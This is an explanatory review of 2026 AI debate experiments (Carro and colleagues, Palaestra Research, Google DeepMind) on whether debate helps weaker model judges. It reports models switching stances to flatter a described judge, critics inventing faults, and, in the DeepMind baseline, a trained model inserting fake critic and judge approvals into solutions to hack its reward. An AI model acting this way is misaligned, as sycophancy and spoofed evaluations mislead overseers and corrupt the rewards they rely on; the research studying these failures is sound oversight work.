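The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model. There was no hidden text, and Carro and colleagues admit that the gap in knowledge between debaters and judge was small.

The researchers asked each model for a clear stance in no more than 50 words, repeated each question five times, and treated the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145 questions.

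They also used entropy to measure how much the answers varied when they repeated the same question. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0. One that splits its responses evenly between the two stances and refusing to answer scores log 3, or about 1.10. The four models averaged between 0.011 and 0.021. GPT-4o would average 0.0124, as it did, if one of its six answers differed from the others on four of the 145 questions and its answers to the rest never varied.

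Dropping the unstable questions made the beliefs easier to measure, but it also removed those on which the models were most undecided. Some of the remaining questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe or a personal trainer should invent qualifications, are hardly matters of opinion. The four models probably agreed on many of them, which makes several of the results harder to interpret.

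### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Before each sequential debate or consultancy, one model chose which side to defend. The researchers told it to convince the judge and gave it a description of the judge that they had written to clash with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty above revenge had to persuade a judge described as vindictive and in favour of vigilante justice.

All four models often switched from their own view to the one the judge seemed to hold. They rarely did so when the researchers left out the description of the judge. The difference was significant both in debate and in consultancy, where the model had no opponent (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models did so more often in debate.

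Carro and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. But the models had also been told to win, and agreeing with the judge is an obvious way to do that. In the open debates on closed questions, Kenton and colleagues had the model argue for its ordinary answer, so it had no chance to adapt its position to a judge.

The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was given no persona, vindictive or otherwise, and was told to be objective. The experiment therefore shows which side models expect to be persuasive, but not whether flattering a biased judge works. A debater that appealed to the judge's supposed love of revenge may have hurt its own case.

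### The advantage of speaking second

Carro and colleagues ran both simultaneous and sequential debates. In the sequential debates, the second debater replied to the first and had the last word. Each side had three turns of about 200 words and was not allowed to concede. Every model debated every other model.

Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of them, and 162 or more wins would be statistically significant. The second debater won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini.

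Carro and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the judge, but the second debater may also have had the easier side to defend. The model that spoke first chose its side, often abandoning its own belief to suit the imaginary judge, and its opponent had to take the other side. If the models mostly shared the same beliefs, the first debater was often defending something like vigilante justice while the second defended the conventional view. Letting the other model speak first did not solve this, because it could also see the description when it chose its side. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to assign sides at random in sequential debates.

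*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) provides independent evidence that order alone can matter. Suttle and Lillis gave 20 model configurations opposing arguments about difficult legal cases. Neither argument replied to the other, so the second side had no extra chance to rebut. Reversing the order still changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same family as Carro and colleagues' judge, chose the second party 59% of the time, but Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on preferred the first.

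People may also favour the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Giving one side the last word therefore does not reliably help or handicap it. Experimenters can deal with this by balancing the order, or by having debaters write simultaneously and showing the judge both orders. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by much of the same team as the 2025 study, used simultaneous debates for this reason.

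### Did sincerity make debaters more persuasive?

The stronger debaters were much the same in both formats, although GPT-4o and Gemini swapped places at the bottom.

| Debater | Elo rating, simultaneous | Elo rating, sequential |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 110.7 | 107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

To measure the effect of sincerity, Carro and colleagues gave each model one rating for debates in which it defended its own belief and another for debates in which it argued against that belief. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their beliefs. In the sequential debates, the difference was larger for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 than for the other two. Claude was about as persuasive as o3 when defending its own view, so most of o3's overall lead over Claude came from debates in which they argued against their beliefs.

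Consultants also won more often when defending what they believed. This was true whether they had chosen their side or the researchers had assigned it, so the advantage can't come only from models choosing the side they believed on easy questions.

But the judge may simply have agreed with the debaters' beliefs. In simultaneous debates, it chose the same stance in an average of 84.5% of the 24 verdicts on each question, regardless of who was defending it. Suppose the debaters' shared belief matches the stance that the judge prefers on 80% of questions. A debater defending its belief would then win

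0.8 × 84.5% + 0.2 × 15.5% ≈ 71%

of its debates, even if sincerity did nothing to improve its arguments. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's own prior beliefs had a substantial influence on its verdicts, but they did not measure those beliefs.

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, offer a strong reason to take this possibility seriously. They gave model judges debates in which both sides' speeches had the same structure, and the side whose claim was true scored higher, by as much as 2.2 points on harmful stereotypes. They also trained a model on about 1,000 documents praising an invented person. The model then rated the bare statement that he was smart 6 out of 7 for persuasiveness, up from 1, and a strong argument against him 1, down from 7. Because the person was invented, the model could not have been recognising the truth.

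A better test would record the judge's own answer first and then include only questions on which the judge disagreed with the debaters. If sincere debaters still won more often, the judge's agreement with them could not explain it.

### Why the better-rated arguments lost more often

Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare arguments outside the debates. For each question, it saw pairs of arguments by the same model, one for the stance the model believed and one against it, without knowing which was which. It judged relevance, clarity and use of evidence separately, and on all three it preferred the arguments that went against the model's belief (p < 0.0001). It judged the sincere arguments slightly less aggressive, choosing the insincere one as the argument that attacked the opponent less only 46.4% of the time (p = 0.0027).

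This is compatible with the finding that sincere debaters won more often, because the two tests measured different things. Claude 3.5 Haiku read a whole debate and decided which stance was right. GPT-5-chat judged how well a single argument was written, without having to agree with it. A lawyer with a weak case may need more examples and more attacks on the other side, and may write a better speech than a lawyer whose case is obvious, but can still lose.

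Carro and colleagues suggest a comparison with human liars, who often tell longer and more elaborate stories because lying takes effort, but they doubt how far it applies to language models. A simpler possibility is that an unpopular stance needs more explanation than a popular one, whether or not the writer believes it. Length may also have influenced the ratings, since Khan and colleagues found that model judges favour longer arguments even when they are worse.

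The bias that Zahraei and colleagues found could explain why sincere debaters won, but it probably doesn't explain why their arguments got lower quality ratings. If GPT-5-chat shared the debaters' beliefs and rated arguments by agreement, it should have rated the sincere arguments higher.

### Measuring success without a correct answer

Judge accuracy can't be measured on questions without a right answer, but researchers can still test whether a debate rewards the right behaviour. Carro and colleagues in effect replace the truth with the debater's belief and measure how much a model gains by defending it. This resembles the agent score difference that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed, which measures the gain from defending the truth.

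A supervisor could also check whether a debater takes the same side no matter who is judging. The four models did badly by this standard. Consistency isn't enough, because a model could defend the same bad view to everyone. But a model that changes its moral advice to suit the listener gives them little independent guidance.

The judge needs its own test. Suttle and Lillis argue that a good judge should be open to persuasion without simply siding with the better advocate. They used 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, and measured how much the verdict depended on which model wrote the arguments. If two advocates win *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> of *n* trials against each other, the judge's persuadability is

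|*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>| ÷ 2*n*.

A judge scores 0.25 if it sides with one advocate in 75 of 100 trials, and 0 if it sides with each advocate equally often. Each advocate argued both sides of the cases, so a high score can't come from one advocate always getting the better case. The judges' average scores across all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. The highest score for the pairing of the strongest and weakest advocates was 0.41, meaning the stronger one won about 91% of the time.

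A low score may reflect a judge's confusion rather than its independence. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but 58% of its verdicts changed when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties. After reading a single argument against its original answer, it changed that answer 82% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's consistent verdicts are also hard to interpret, because it may have recognised the stronger case each time or largely ignored the debates.

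Even a consistent model judge may not predict how people would respond. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models and people on whether an argument had changed someone's mind. Models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to novelty and emotion. Carro and colleagues used no human judges, so their persuasiveness ratings may not apply to people.

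### From sincerity to honesty

Carro and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Besides the doubts about the judge, that conclusion depends on whether a model's stable answer is really a belief, and they call their own test relatively weak. Many of the questions asked what the model would do, such as whether it would keep working on a weapon, and the answers are closer to preferences than to beliefs. Arguing for the other choice might then be role-play rather than lying.

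A model may also give the same answer consistently without being committed to it. In the legal experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a large reasoning budget gave its usual verdict 97% of the time when it read no arguments. When Suttle and Lillis showed it that verdict followed by a user's argument for the other side, it switched in 55% of trials.

Even if the beliefs are real and sincerity does make debaters more persuasive, debate won't necessarily favour the truth. On a factual question, suppose two copies of a model share a belief, and the copy defending it wins 60% of the time. If the belief is correct with probability *p*, the judge will choose the correct answer with probability

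0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*).

This is 58% when the model is right on 90% of questions, but 46% when it is right on 30%. The advantage of sincerity helps the judge when the model is right but misleads it when the model is wrong. Supervisors most need help with mistakes that a model sincerely believes, and in those cases the sincere debater argues for the wrong answer.

The advantage may also come from the models' honesty training. Rewarding a model for winning could teach it to argue equally well for either side, or change what it says it believes. *Polarized Speech* (Kish, 2022) describes a study that found a similar effect in people. Competitive debaters who received their positions at random persuaded themselves that their side was better, even when it went against their own beliefs.

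## When a critic helps a weaker judge on code and logic, 2026

When two copies of a model debate on assigned sides, one of them usually has to argue against its own belief. Proposer-critic debate removes that requirement by having one model write a solution and a second model say whether it agrees and why. Palaestra Research used this format in 2026 to find out why debate had helped some judges and not others when the judge could see the whole problem.

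### Mostly negative results in February

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that judges generally did worse with debate than with consultancy. GPT-5-nano judged arguments by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged arguments by Qwen3-8B, one of Alibaba's open models. The tasks were Python programming problems and ARC-AGI grid puzzles. In some debates one model proposed a solution and the other criticised it, and in others both proposed solutions. Across 16 combinations of task, models and format, debate did worse than consultancy in 11, tied in four and did better in one. Judges that saw only the solutions usually did at least as well as judges that read a transcript.

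The worst result came from the GPT-5 models on programming problems with two proposers. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako thought that the judge concluded one proposer had to be right because it saw two confident models answering each other's objections.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, later attributed the losses to errors in the programming benchmark instead. One problem asked for a series with one entry per day, including both the start and end dates. That makes ten entries for 1 to 10 January, but the tests required nine. A judge that accepted a program that followed these instructions was therefore marked wrong, and a critic could win by pointing to a faulty test. Such errors can't explain all 11 losses, because only eight of the 16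 combinations used programming problems, so at least three losses came from the grid puzzles.

### The May experiment

For the new study, published in May, the researchers chose harder tasks and mostly stronger models. They used 976 problems from CodeContests+, a set of competitive programming problems in which a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid without a mistake.

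The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic, a copy of the same model, chose whether to agree with it. Both then wrote speeches simultaneously in each of two rounds, and neither could change position. Finally the judge, a weaker model that could see the problem and the solution, labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The critic was told that it would win by agreeing with a correct solution and lose by agreeing with a wrong one, so it had no reason to invent objections.

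The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended the same kind of solution without a critic. Elasky and colleagues also tested two shorter formats, one in which the judge saw only the solution and one in which it also saw the critic's opening statement.

### Why they did not use plain accuracy

Most of the proposed solutions were correct, so a judge could score well by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. For each of the two groups, the F1 score is

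2*c* ÷ (2*c* + *e*),

where *c* is the number of solutions in that group that the judge labelled properly and *e* is the judge's total number of mistakes. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all 100 has an F1 score of 150 ÷ 175, or 0.86, for the correct solutions and zero for the wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. Another judge accepts 60 of the 75 correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Its F1 scores are 0.83 and 0.55, so its macro-F1 is 0.69. Both judges are right 75% of the time, but the first doesn't help distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones.

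### Gains on three pairings out of five

The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, then the judge's macro-F1 and the gain in points (one point is 0.01). A number such as 122B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Open consultancy | Debate | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
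| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 0.62 | 0.77 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

The gains on the first three pairings are large for a test where the judge could see everything. The other two results rule out gains above about four points.

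About half of the 14-point gain on the first pairing depended on how the researchers instructed the judge. Their original prompt told it to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test of the solution. With a simpler prompt, the judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77 while its score after debate barely changed, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. The sceptical instructions had made the judge reject good solutions when there was no critic. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat the logic experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains may be inflated too.

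Julian Michael, the first author of the 2023 study that introduced consultancy, worried that using macro-F1 might favour debate. A judge that guesses at random scores higher if it accepts half of the solutions than if it accepts 90% of them, and consultancy makes judges accept more. The researchers replied in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?* by calculating what random judges would have scored on the first pairing if they had accepted solutions as often as the real judges did. These scores differed by about one point, compared with the 14 they had found. Plain accuracy also rose on the three successful pairings, by 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points.

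Debate helped mainly by making judges reject more wrong solutions. With the large Qwen models, the share of all solutions that were wrong but accepted fell from 16.0% after consultancy to 8.7% after debate. It fell from 18.3% to 8.3% with Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus. Judges rejected correct solutions about as rarely after debate as after consultancy. If developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, accepting wrong solutions does more damage than rejecting right ones, because it rewards the model for flawed work.

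When Opus 4.5 judged from the solution alone, however, it was too quick to reject answers that it couldn't have found itself. A critic's opening statement raised its acceptance rate by 33 percentage points for correct solutions and by 8.5 points for wrong ones. So a critic that is free to agree can also help by reassuring the judge.

### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

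Debate can fail even when the debaters are better at checking solutions than at writing them. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of problems on their own and assessed 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. They were better at checking in all five pairings, including the two in which debate failed.

The table below compares the critic's macro-F1, calculated from the errors it reported, with the judge's. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

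| Debater and judge | Judge seeing only the solution | Critic | Judge after debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
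| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was 12 to 20 points better than the judge, and the judge's score after debate was close to the critic's. In the other two, the critic had little or nothing to add. Elasky and colleagues describe the gpt-oss critic as only slightly worse than its judge, but by their error counts it was about six points worse.

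The figures for checking are less certain. A Claude Opus model read the transcripts and decided whether the judge had done its own checking, for instance by tracing the program, or had only repeated what a debater had written. No human checked these labels, and one of the pairings consisted of Opus models. The fall from 67–82% to 16–31% for gpt-oss is probably too large for labelling errors to explain, but the near-perfect scores for Opus are more doubtful.

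### What the transcripts show

One programming problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which comes from joining all the other nodes directly to the root. The proposer's program used *n* as the lower limit. Given three nodes and a target total of 3, it would have output "Yes" and built a tree with a total of 5.

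Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem statement, added one trivial case, and accepted the program. After a debate in which the critic brought up the lower bound, the judge derived the bound again, tried three nodes with a total of 3, and rejected the program. The critic had reduced a large question about the program to a small sum that the judge could do. But the critic made a mistake in one of its opening checks. For a tree with two nodes and a total of 2, it marked the program's "Yes" as right, although the smallest possible total is 3.

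In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly pointed out that the proposer's program failed when the input was zero. In a table of test cases, the judge wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero. It dismissed the objection and reported 99% confidence in its verdict. Gemini Pro 1.5 had ignored correct objections in a similar way in the 2024 logic puzzles.

A judge can also go wrong by doing its own checking. In another debate between the large Qwen models, the program was correct and the critic agreed that it was, but the judge ruled it incorrect because of a bug that the preceding line of code made impossible. Elasky and colleagues suspect that their instruction to build an independent test encouraged the judge to invent bugs like this one, so they tried the simpler prompt.

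Critics also made up faults, much more often on code than on logic. They objected to a correct solution in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates and in at most 1.7% of the puzzle debates. The judge can see several example grids that an invented puzzle rule has to fit, but it can't run a program, so a wrong account of what the program does can look convincing.

### One critique is nearly enough

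Removing everything after the critic's opening statement made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems, and its macro-F1 changed by little more than a point. With the large Qwen models, the short version cost about a third as much to run.

Kenton and colleagues had also found that one round worked as well as three, but their debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. Here the critic reads the solution before writing its opening statement, so that statement is already a rebuttal. The result therefore shows that judges gain little from hearing the two models argue about the criticism, but not that judges can do without the criticism.

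Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not help either. The researchers tried this on the two Qwen pairings, with two independent consultants each defending its own solution. The judge did no better than with one consultant in the larger pairing (p = 0.24) and significantly worse in the smaller one. Arnesen and colleagues had more success with two consultants, but theirs always defended opposite answers, whereas two that choose freely will often make the same mistake.

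More rounds may still matter when a model adapts to the judge. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) used 28 questions and imitated the effect of training by picking the solutions that did best with a weak judge. Adding a reply to the critic made the chosen solutions more accurate on programming problems and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but less accurate on formal proofs.

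### How well the explanation holds up

With only five pairings, a measure unrelated to debate would still have a one in ten chance of placing the three successful pairings above the other two, because there are ten ways to pick three out of five. Elasky and colleagues also considered other explanations before settling on this one, which makes a lucky match more likely. They call it a hypothesis that fits their experiments, not an established law.

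Also, no pairing met only one of the two requirements. The judge checked the critic's claims whenever the critic was clearly better than the judge, and mostly didn't when the critic was no better. Testing whether checking matters would require pairing a much better critic with a judge that doesn't check. Such a judge might gain just as much by copying the critic's verdict. Copying would have given macro-F1 scores of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.74 in the three successful pairings, about the same as the judges achieved.

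There is some evidence that the judges accepted the critic's claims without checking them. The June 2026 version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* says the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that successful judges verify. With the large Qwen models, the judge's recall, the proportion of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that fall must be because critics tend to be wrong on the hardest problems. But a judge that checked the critic's claims should have caught more of its mistakes.

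The gpt-oss judge doesn't appear to take the critic's word for things. If it had copied its critic, its score would have fallen from 0.79 to 0.73, but it stayed at 0.79. The judge may have ignored the critic or checked more than the reviews of its transcripts suggest.

General capability is a simpler explanation, because the three successful pairings contained the most capable models. The gap in ability between debater and judge doesn't predict success, at least on code, where Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B had the largest gap in solo solve rates, 13 points, and gained nothing. A minimum level of ability in the judge would be a better predictor, since the successful judge on code also solved the most problems alone. But Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the logic puzzles and still gained 14 points, so the minimum would have to apply to the judge's ability to judge answers, not to solve problems.

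The best test of whether the critic's advantage over the judge matters changed only the judge. Elasky and colleagues gave the large Qwen models' transcripts to Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written them. Debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, and to 1.9 with the simpler prompt, which was not significant. The new judge scored much higher after consultancy (0.81 instead of 0.69) and about the same after debate (0.84 instead of 0.83). This supports the claim that the critic's advantage matters, since that advantage had shrunk, and counts against the idea that more capable judges simply get more out of debate. It doesn't rule out that judges below some level can't use even a very good critic. The researchers tried a similar replacement for Qwen3-4B, but discarded the results because the new judge so often got stuck repeating itself.

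### The 2024 judges

The explanation fits the weakest and strongest judges that Kenton and colleagues tried on closed questions. Gemma 7B may have been unable to check the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as its debaters. It is harder to explain why GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 gained little or nothing, since their debaters were stronger than they were. They may not have checked the arguments, but nobody has measured how often they did, or how well the debaters could have classified the answers.

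The comparison is also limited because the 2026 critic could agree or disagree, and its choice gave the judge information even if the judge didn't understand the argument. The 2024 debaters gave no such signal because they were assigned sides, so each answer always had a debater supporting it. Some of the larger gains in 2026 may therefore come from the critic's vote alone. Researchers could measure how much by showing the judge only the word "agree" or "disagree". Elasky and colleagues say that their test does not carry over neatly to debates with assigned sides.

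### Maths, and a critic with no reason to lie

The researchers at first left maths out. In trial debates, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which they were unlikely to have memorised. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so a critic could find a real error in the reasoning and still be wrong to reject the solution. *When does debate help a weak judge?* originally described maths problems as almost suitable as a testbed, but in June the researchers added results from three sets of them.

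| Debater and judge | Solution only | Open consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The researchers count the first two pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy by 15.5 and 6.4 points. But consultancy did worse than showing the judge the solution alone in all three pairings, because the proposer's defence persuaded judges to accept wrong answers. Full debate scored five points higher than the solution alone with the large Qwen models, the same with gpt-oss, and five points lower with the small Qwen judge. On maths, much of debate's lead over consultancy therefore comes from undoing harm caused by the proposer's speeches. The code and logic successes do not have this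 weakness, because debate beat the solution-only judge there by 15 to 19 points.

Michael's other objection was that the format is "a scaffolded grader", a judge with an assistant, rather than a debate. The researchers accept that it is not adversarial. If a supervisor could count on the critic to be honest and to classify solutions better than the judge, the supervisor could simply take the critic's word, and the judge would be useful only when the critic was mistaken or dishonest. The experiments on code and logic include mistaken critics, but none that had been rewarded for misleading the judge. In 2026, other researchers trained critics to win, using maths problems.

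## Training debaters on maths problems, 2026

Most of the experiments before 2026 were inference-only, meaning that researchers prompted existing models to debate without training them on the judge's decisions. These experiments don't show whether debate works as a way of training models, which is what Irving and colleagues proposed. A prompted debater argues in whatever way it already can, while a debater in training tries many arguments on the same judge and learns to repeat the ones that win. The winning arguments may be clearer explanations or tricks that this judge falls for. On closed questions, making prompted debaters more persuasive by picking the best of a few drafts had not made judges clearly more accurate, but this method changes a debater far less than training does.

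In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to argue assigned sides about stories hidden from the judge. In 2026, researchers trained them on maths problems that the judge could see in full and that the model had to solve for itself. This also changed the measure of success. The accuracy of the trained model's first answer matters more than the judge's accuracy, because a developer would use only that answer.

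### Reinforcement learning from AI feedback and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the people who score outputs in RLHF. A developer might use it because many qualities, such as whether a program is easy to maintain, are hard to test automatically, and because people can't quickly read the record of a long task.

Reward hacking is when a model learns to exploit errors in its reward instead of doing the task better. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. A model that solves 70% of its problems gets an average reward of 0.72, and can raise it by solving more of them. If the model then finds a style of writing that makes the judge accept 95% of solutions, right or wrong, its reward rises to 0.95 and it no longer gains anything by getting the answer right.

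A judge weaker than the model it scores is especially vulnerable to reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent could prevent this by pointing out errors the judge would otherwise miss. The study came out in August 2026 and, like the broad test of 2024, was from Google DeepMind.

### The DeepMind experiment

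The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not updated during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The researchers trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model being trained began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

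A debate went as follows:

1. The proposer reasoned in private and wrote a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic read the problem and the solution, also reasoned in private, and wrote a short critique.
3. In some runs, the proposer then wrote a rebuttal.
4. The judge read everything except the private reasoning and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times independently.

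The proposer's reward was *r*, the share of votes that accepted the answer, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model played both roles and learned from both.

These rewards never gave the critic credit for agreeing with a correct solution. In one version, the researchers instructed it to be an honest broker and confirm solutions that had no serious flaw. But a critic that did so would probably get nothing, while one that won two votes out of eight with a quibble would get 0.25. Early in training the critic often conceded, and by the end it rarely did. The researchers also tried instructing it to give the strongest evidence against the solution, and it ended up behaving the same way.

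Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this in a post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side whatever the facts, and say the critic may even lie, as long as the proposer's first solution becomes more accurate.

The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge scored the solution without a critic. The researchers also trained a model with the answer key, rewarding it 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its performance is roughly the best one could expect from training with any judge. In the other runs, they used the answer key only to measure the results.

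### Measuring the judge's reliability

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. The MCC uses four counts: correct solutions that the judge accepts (*TP*), wrong solutions that it rejects (*TN*), wrong solutions that it accepts (*FP*) and correct solutions that it rejects (*FN*).

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

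A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. The figures below are invented and cover 100 solutions, 75 of them correct.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 75% | 0.38 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 74 of 75 | 2 of 25 | 76% | 0.17 |
| Fooled by the critic | 15 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 39% | 0.19 |

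Like macro-F1, the MCC falls when a judge accepts almost everything, even if the judge's accuracy stays steady. It also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject good solutions, so it can be used to detect exploitation by either player. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the MCC during training.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on test problems |
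|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

The percentage is much less certain than the ranking, because it is a ratio of two small differences and the answer-key figure comes from a single run. The share would be about two thirds if that run's true peak were 75.9%, the low end of its margin of error, and less than a quarter if debate's true peak were 73.7%, the low end of its own. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

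With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising, whereas with debate it levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so wouldn't know when to stop the baseline run. Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important than the two-point difference in peak accuracy.

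### How the judge's reliability changed

The judge's MCC fell steadily in the baseline but remained stable for much longer with debate. In the baseline, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, while more of the solutions came to include text made to look like the judge's or a critic's assessment. About 90% of solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%.

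One baseline solution was for a problem in which a boss puts letters 1 to 9, in that order, on top of a pile during the day. A secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. The task was to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters in the afternoon.

The model counted 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, combinations of letters 1 to 7 that could still be in the pile, and treated letter 9 as always the next one typed. It then added several lines in which an imaginary critic and judge approved the answer. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it. But letter 9 might already be typed, or might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over all 128 combinations gives 704. The only mistake is an unstated assumption,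 which a critic could point out in one sentence.

In another problem, a critic limited to 100 words did something similar. The proposer had to find the minimum of an expression, subject to a cubic equation having three positive roots. It calculated the boundary of the range where three real roots were impossible, and assumed that they existed at the boundary itself. The critic objected that the equation had only one real root there, so the expression could not reach the proposed minimum. The judge ruled against the solution.

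The critic pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority.

The comparison over time has a weakness, because the proposer had less opportunity to learn how to fool the judge by any given step of debate training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. This could explain part of the delay before the MCC declined, though it can't easily explain debate's higher peak. Comparing debate with a baseline trained at the same slower rate would show how much of the delay it explains. However, Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that the players had finished learning. When they matched earlier and later versions against each other, the proposer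 stopped improving consistently about 40% of the way through training, and the critic after about 25%.

### A weaker judge and an extra turn

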